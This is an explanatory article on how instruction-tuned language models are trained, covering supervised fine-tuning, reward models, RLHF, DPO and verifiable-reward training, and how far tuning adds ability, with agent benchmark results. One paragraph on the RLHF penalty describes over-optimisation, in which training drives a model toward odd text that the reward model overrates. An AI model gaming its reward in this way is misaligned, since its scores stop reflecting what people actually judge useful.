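# Instruction-tuned language models and the distance to AI that can do any job

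## What is an instruction-tuned language model, and how is one made?

An instruction-tuned language model is a text predictor that its developers have trained further to do what people ask. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. A user types a request in ordinary language and the model writes a response, which may be an explanation, a translation or a computer program. Developers have since trained these models to carry out long tasks, and some expect them to lead to AI that can do any job as well as a human. Others doubt this, and part of the disagreement is about what the training does to a model.

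### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, which can produce a whole page one token at a time. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

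Training begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that follows. If the model gave that token a probability p, its loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The procedure makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss, and repeating this over billions of tokens produces a base model.

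This procedure does not favour an answer over any other plausible continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later training stages, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a reasonable prediction because questions on the web often come in lists. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point to the many sites that consist of trivia questions and their answers.

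The same thing happened to paying customers of GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of the variables was for. It wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and stopped there. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of their attempts.

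### Prompting by example

Users of GPT-3 worked around the problem by writing text whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. For a translation into French, they might list several English words with their French equivalents, then add a new English word at the end. Giving the model examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens. They usually fitted between 10 and 100 worked examples into that window and did not change the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

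Prompting of this kind was sensitive to wording. Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instruction with GPT-3 on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about half the answers right. The wording that Brown and colleagues had used scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%. Finding a good prompt also took skill. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the winning text became a baseline in their experiments.

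### Supervised fine-tuning

Instruction tuning changes the weights so that users no longer need such tricks. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and train the base model on the pairs. The loss is the same as before, with one difference that Lambert describes as standard practice: it covers only the tokens of the response. The model therefore learns to write responses and does not learn to write users' questions. For a request x and a response y made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss is

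−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where π stands for the model and each term is the probability it gave to the next token of the response, given the request and the response so far. Developers also wrap every conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After training, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is a reliable cue for a reply. The steps are gentler than in pretraining: Lambert puts the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, at a tenth to a hundredth of the earlier value.

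Two groups showed in 2021 that training a model on some kinds of request improves its performance on others. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a 137-billion-parameter Google base model and 62 existing research datasets, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset that turned its entries into plain instructions. They then sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, withheld a whole cluster from training, and tested the model on that cluster, so a model tested on logical inference between sentences had seen no inference task during tuning.

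The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were given only an instruction. Wei and colleagues then removed the instructions from the training data, leaving only inputs and outputs. Performance on the withheld tasks fell substantially, so practice on many tasks does not fully explain the gain. Tuning helped little on tasks already written as unfinished sentences, which a base model already handles. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven such tasks.

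T0, from Sanh and colleagues, was much smaller, at 11 billion parameters. It too drew on 62 datasets, but 36 contributors in eight countries wrote the prompts in response to an open call, and the prompts varied more in length and style. On four types of task held back for testing, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, though GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. Adding more prompts per dataset raised the typical score and generally reduced the sensitivity to wording that had been the weakness of few-shot prompting.

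The two projects got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. They suggest that the difference may come from their more varied prompts or from their base model's training, in which it learned first to fill in missing words and only later to predict the next word. They did not test either explanation.

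### The reward model

Demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and each gives the model one response to imitate without showing which other responses would be better or worse. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response automatically.

The usual version is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which gives every option a hidden strength and takes the probability of choosing option i over option j to be i's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strengths are e^r, where r is the reward model's score, dividing top and bottom by the preferred option's strength gives

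P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here x is the request, y_w is the response the human chose (the winner), y_l is the one the human rejected (the loser), and r(x, y) is the score for response y to request x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

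Suppose the chosen response gets a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a human prefers the chosen response is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the human had picked the other response, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.18. The loss would have been 1.70, and the update to the weights would have been much larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss. A single reward therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point.

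For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each of about 33,000 requests, a labeler ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some labelers' rankings predicted other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

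### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to requests, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on about 31,000 requests that needed no human labels. The whole sequence, from human comparisons to a tuned model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

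The quantity that training maximises is the average over requests and responses of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)).

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model, kept frozen as a reference, gives to the same response. The average of the logarithm over the new model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away.

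The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on pairs of responses that came mostly from the supervised model, so its scores are most reliable for similar text. Without the penalty, training would push the new model towards whatever text scores highest, including odd text that no labeler ever saw and that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and the penalty limits it by keeping the new model's responses close to the kind of text that the reward model scores most reliably.

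The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the supervised model gave equal probability to the two earlier responses, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the ideal tuned model with β = 1 is about 4.5 times as likely to produce the better one. With β = 0.1, it is more than three million times as likely. A small β therefore makes the tuned model depend heavily on the reward model, which agrees with people about seven times in ten.

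### What InstructGPT achieved

Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt in 71%. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 requests produced part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added more. In tasks where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

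These figures measure which response people liked better on the kind of request OpenAI's customers sent. Some of the judges had also produced the training data, which could have biased the results, but labelers who had produced none of it showed about the same preferences. The requests might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written many of them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

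OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively, and even the model with only supervised fine-tuning did better than both. This is probably because of the choice of tasks. Research datasets lean towards classification and short answers, which a computer can mark, but those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For a general assistant, a modest number of examples that resembled real requests seems to have helped more than a very large number of examples from research datasets.

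InstructGPT had faults that came from its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, which may have taught the reward model to score hedging highly. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the updates recovered most of the loss. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its programming interface in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November.

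### Later variants and current practice

RLHF is laborious, since it needs a separate reward model and a training loop that generates fresh responses throughout. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in May 2023, does without both. It starts from the exact solution given above and turns it round, so that the reward is written in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Put into the pairwise loss, this gives

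−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_SFT(y_l | x)]).

Developers can minimise this directly on a fixed set of human choices, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Lambert recounts that the method had little visible effect for several months, then spread quickly among open models once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

Language models now also produce some of the training data. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeler and picks the better of two responses, often using written criteria. Models write many of the demonstrations too. Tülu 3, an open recipe released in late 2024 by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, used about a million supervised examples, most of them generated by models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. InstructGPT had used 13,000, with people writing the responses.

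Recent models are still trained in much the same sequence as in 2022. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how such training changes models, reports that OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a unit test replaces the reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor family from the same institute, released with its training data and intermediate versions as well as the final weights. Olmo 3 has separate lines for explicit reasoning and for conversation, both of which go through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and an experimental line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

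Larger projects now train several specialist models and merge them into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving one model supervised fine-tuning and general reinforcement learning, then training twelve specialist versions of it, including one for coding and one for office work. The developers then merged the twelve into the released model by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own responses and is trained at each token to bring its probabilities closer to those of a specialist teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar method with specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields. Training methods still differ considerably between laboratories, and the most successful commercial developers do not publish theirs in full.

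Several of these specialists are agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and choose its next step. The software that gives the model its tools, notes, files and instructions is called a scaffold. Training data now include agent work from an early stage. For example, the supervised examples for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model small enough to run on a user's own device, cover tool use and multi-step tasks as well as ordinary requests. An agent's weights normally don't change while it works, so whatever it finds out has to fit into the context window or go into notes that the scaffold keeps.

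## Did instruction tuning add ability, or make existing ability usable?

InstructGPT was far more useful than GPT-3, although OpenAI tuned it on very little text compared with GPT-3's pretraining data. One explanation is that the base model already had nearly all the knowledge and skill, and tuning only selected a manner of response, so that the model gave the helpful answers it could already write every time. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning, and better assistants will come mainly from better base models. Otherwise, developers can also use training after pretraining to teach skills that a job requires.

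### The case for pretraining

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from a research dataset. They used no human preference data or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied requests and better-written responses improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

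The 43% includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 prompts themselves. They measured which response people liked, and that is a weak test of whether a model can solve a hard problem.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with its base model token by token. The tuned model responded to 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The choices it ranked lowest were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they tended to come early in the response.

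This is good evidence that the facts in the responses came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text and never had to reach an answer on its own. In a long solution, the few tokens that determine the method can matter more than all the others.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before every request, containing a description of a good assistant and three carefully styled examples, without changing the weights. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's tuned version. With the smaller Llama-2-7b, Meta's tuned version scored higher than the base version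 with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33. Lin and colleagues add that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and use as agents.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports a less favourable retest of URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations. URIAL was competitive on the first turn, but it matched the official tuned versions for only two base models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it did much worse, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-up questions.

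The main evidence for a large commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave multiple-choice questions from a range of exams to the base version of GPT-4 and to the version trained with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. But multiple choice suits a base model, which only has to give the right letter the highest probability. The comparison doesn't show whether base GPT-4 could have written a usable legal memo on request.

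### The case that tuning adds something

FLAN's results are hard to explain if tuning only sets the manner of a response. Wei and colleagues tested the model on types of task that were absent from its tuning data. In one experiment, they held back three clusters, each a type of task, and tuned on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-back tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven.

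Model size also mattered. Tuning harmed the small models but brought substantial gains on unfamiliar tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters. If tuning taught only a manner of response, it should not take seven kinds of task or tens of billions of parameters. Even so, some of the gain was a substitute for few-shot prompting, because FLAN with only an instruction generally did as well as or better than its base model with worked examples.

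Google extended the approach in 2022 with Flan-PaLM. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Flan-PaLM was tuned on 1,836 tasks and that its 540-billion-parameter version beat the untuned model by 9.4% on average. The tuning data also included worked reasoning, so the variety of tasks may account for only part of the gain.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's claim on problems with right and wrong answers. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it preferred the first copy's in 84.4% of cases. Preference tests like LIMA's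 can therefore favor a model that is only about a third as accurate as the alternative.

The same researchers tuned models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. Scores followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, doubling the examples would multiply the score by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. A small set of examples is therefore not enough for some tasks. But Raghavendra and colleagues leave open the possibility that the extra examples taught the models to apply reasoning they already had.

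### Present, reachable and reliable

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if we distinguish three levels of ability. An ability is present if some prompt, or some number of attempts, elicits it. It is reachable if an ordinary request elicits it. It is reliable enough to sell if an ordinary request works often enough that people will pay for the result.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure the gap between present and reachable. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a chosen score:

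C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and P_θ a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs, and their figures are upper limits on that minimum.

The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program that small cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the skill must have been present already. The best score from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model was 67.6%, which took about 5 million bits. The tuned version needed at most about 10,000 bits to get close to its own best score.

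Tuning also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The tuning data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the improvement.

Post-training can also make a model more reliable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on the same GSM8K problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, every version solved between 94% and 97% of them. With a single attempt, the base model solved 56%, the conversational model 80% and the reasoning model 93%. Sixteen attempts help only someone who can recognise the right answer, and people who ask for an answer often cannot. Taking the base model's most common answer removed the need to recognise it and raised the model's score by 24 percentage points, roughly to the conversational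 model's level, but required 16 times as much computation.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with up to a trillion parameters and allowed 20 attempts per problem. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, the largest base models did slightly better than their tuned versions, which agrees with the GPT-4 result. Kimi-K2, for instance, scored 97.9% before tuning and 95.8% after.

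Instruction tuning does not always harm small models, as it did in FLAN. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%. However, tuning data now commonly includes mathematics, and on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the smallest model fell from 42.7% to 30.4%. Munjal and colleagues sampled the base models differently, which may have favoured the base models, so the smaller differences mean little.

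FLAN's other negative result was that tuning does little for tasks resembling ordinary text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar result, with base Qwen-3 models slightly better than tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a calculation. The base models gave the correct number even after the wrong verb, so they could do the calculation but did not use it when choosing the verb. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that on questions about real-world statistics, the tuned model did at least as well overall as the base model in every model family tested, though it did worse on some individual tasks.

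The evidence therefore supports LIMA's claim about the source of knowledge better than its claim about skill. Most of an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining. Tuning can make the assistant use that knowledge correctly much more often, but 1,000 general examples do not achieve this for mathematics.

### What tuning costs

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI found that base GPT-4 was well calibrated and that later training made it considerably worse. The effect persists in newer models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, tuning left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy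 at about 72% but raised its calibration error from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points.

The error rose for all three models on all three tests. When the models instead stated a probability in words, tuning reduced the error in six of the nine cases, though it often remained large. Poor calibration makes a model harder to use at work, because users cannot tell from its confidence which answers to check.

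Tuning also makes responses more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned Olmo 3 models kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When they counted only correct responses, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they were much more like one another.

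Predictability is a fault in some tasks. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for random numbers from 0 to 10, and the tuned versions chose 7 far too often. They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities for each move. Per hundred games, the 70-billion-parameter base model had 15 more losses than wins, and Meta's tuned version had 50 more losses than wins. In a small contest, people found the base models' poems more original and the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

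Researchers disagree about how far prompting can undo this. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough, but the change they tested was switching off a model's explicit reasoning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that prompting reliably increased measured variety. They also argue that earlier work overstated the similarity, since any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common.

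### The assistants of 2022 and 2023

Despite these drawbacks, tuning turned a research tool into a product. Someone with no skill at prompting could ask ChatGPT for a translation, a letter or a short program, and usually get a relevant response. Tuning also made some answers more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF produced a large improvement.

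These assistants still handled one request at a time. The user divided a project into requests, supplied the documents, ran the code, noticed mistakes and asked again. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 made up facts, could be confidently wrong without double-checking its work, and did not learn from experience. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where test takers are given the facts they need and only have to answer the questions. A lawyer also has to find out what the client needs, obtain the documents, file the papers and return to the case the following week, and in 2023 a person still had to do all of that.

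## What has been added since to turn assistants into workers?

The assistants of 2023 answered individual requests and left the user to manage the project. Since then, developers have trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, and have let them reason at length before responding. They have also connected models to tools, given them records that persist beyond the context window, and had many of them work on the same project.

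### Training on answers that a program can check

RLHF depends on a reward model that only approximates human judgment. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be more reliable because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People don't have to write demonstrations or compare responses. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly for RLHF until OpenAI's o1 showed that the method could produce reasoning on a large scale.

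The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared in January of that year. For each question, the current model writes a group of G attempts, which receive rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a success on a hard question changes the model more than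 a success on an easy one.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well a typical attempt would do. The mean score of a group of attempts at the same problem serves the same purpose with much less computation. DeepSeek kept a cap on how far one update can change a probability, and a small Kullback–Leibler penalty like the one in RLHF.

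DeepSeek first applied the method to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors.

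### Does this training add ability?

The AIME result could mean that the model learned new mathematics, or that it learned to do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

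Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared on coding problems, where guessing almost never passes the tests.

However, a high pass@k shows only that a model can solve a problem, and users need it to do so reliably. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but a user who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Improving single-attempt accuracy is therefore valuable for work even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the improvement comes from.

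Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, another 2025 project, presented evidence that it does. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), prolonged training uncovered behaviour that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why both groups could find support. It points out that, under the formula above, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards and their mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues therefore found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement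 learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled the starting point directly. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation in full. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. When the reward also gave credit for getting closer, training could teach behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. Clay and colleagues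 could design such a reward because they already knew the target, which is seldom true of difficult work.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks the component skills, it needs other training first. In tests on three small models, Qu found that some could reliably carry out every component but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to start the learning.

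These experiments used artificial tasks or models much smaller than the best commercial ones, whose developers also use demonstrations and distillation in training. The full training of commercial models can lead to new results. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The announcement does not separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining.

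### Reasoning before the answer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to begin with the answer, it can do very little computation on a hard problem and has no chance to catch a mistake. Writing out intermediate steps first adds computation, and each step stays in the context window, where later steps can use it.

DeepSeek did not reward length, but R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, until it was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering. It increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length jumped. This is fairly direct evidence that the earlier cap had been limiting the model's performance.

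Users can now choose how much reasoning to pay for. Anthropic's models have effort levels from low to max. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November 2026 Anthropic advised giving most tasks to its mid-priced Opus 5.5 at medium effort. A better model can need less reasoning for the same result. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort.

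### Tools and computer use

DeepSeek-R1 could not look anything up or use a calculator, however long it reasoned. Tools let a model do both. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a command to run a program, in a format the scaffold recognises. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. For computer use, the scaffold supplies a screenshot and the model responds with a click, some typing or a short program. The agent can then work in software that has no special connection for AI, including the old internal systems in many offices.

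*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests this with 108 assignments on a real desktop with 31 simulated websites, including email, a bank and team chat. The median assignment takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version of the test. Assignments have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which are used to calculate two scores. The partial score is the average credit earned across checkpoints. Full completion, the measure that the research group Epoch AI charts, counts only assignments in which every checkpoint passes.

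In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best partial score, 54.8%, but fully completed only 20.6% of the assignments. Completion rates also fell as assignments got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of assignments that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

More reasoning had limited benefit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of assignments with about 37,000 output tokens per assignment, at a cost of about $25. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens and cost about $72. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 8.3% of assignments at maximum effort and 9.3% at medium.

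Newer models do much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per assignment, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit, so they do not mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the work, and OpenAI gives no figure for full completion. They also cover only the assignments that work without internet access, and the times come from a simulation. In Steel.dev's table, the highest full-completion rate not flagged for altered tasks is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Fable 5.1 after modifying some tasks and the grading. Full completion has risen by at least half since the first tests, but models still miss at least one checkpoint in most assignments.

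### Notes that outlast the context window

An agent that takes hundreds of steps accumulates text and screenshots that eventually fill its context window, even though windows are now far larger than GPT-3's. Models have also become better at using long windows. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must pick out the right passage from eight similar ones in a long text. With texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%.

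The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the work so far and continues with the summary in place of the original text. This lets a session continue almost indefinitely, but each summary can leave something out, and after several rounds the model is summarising its own summaries. A coding agent might keep the fact that a fix failed but lose the reason, then try the same fix again.

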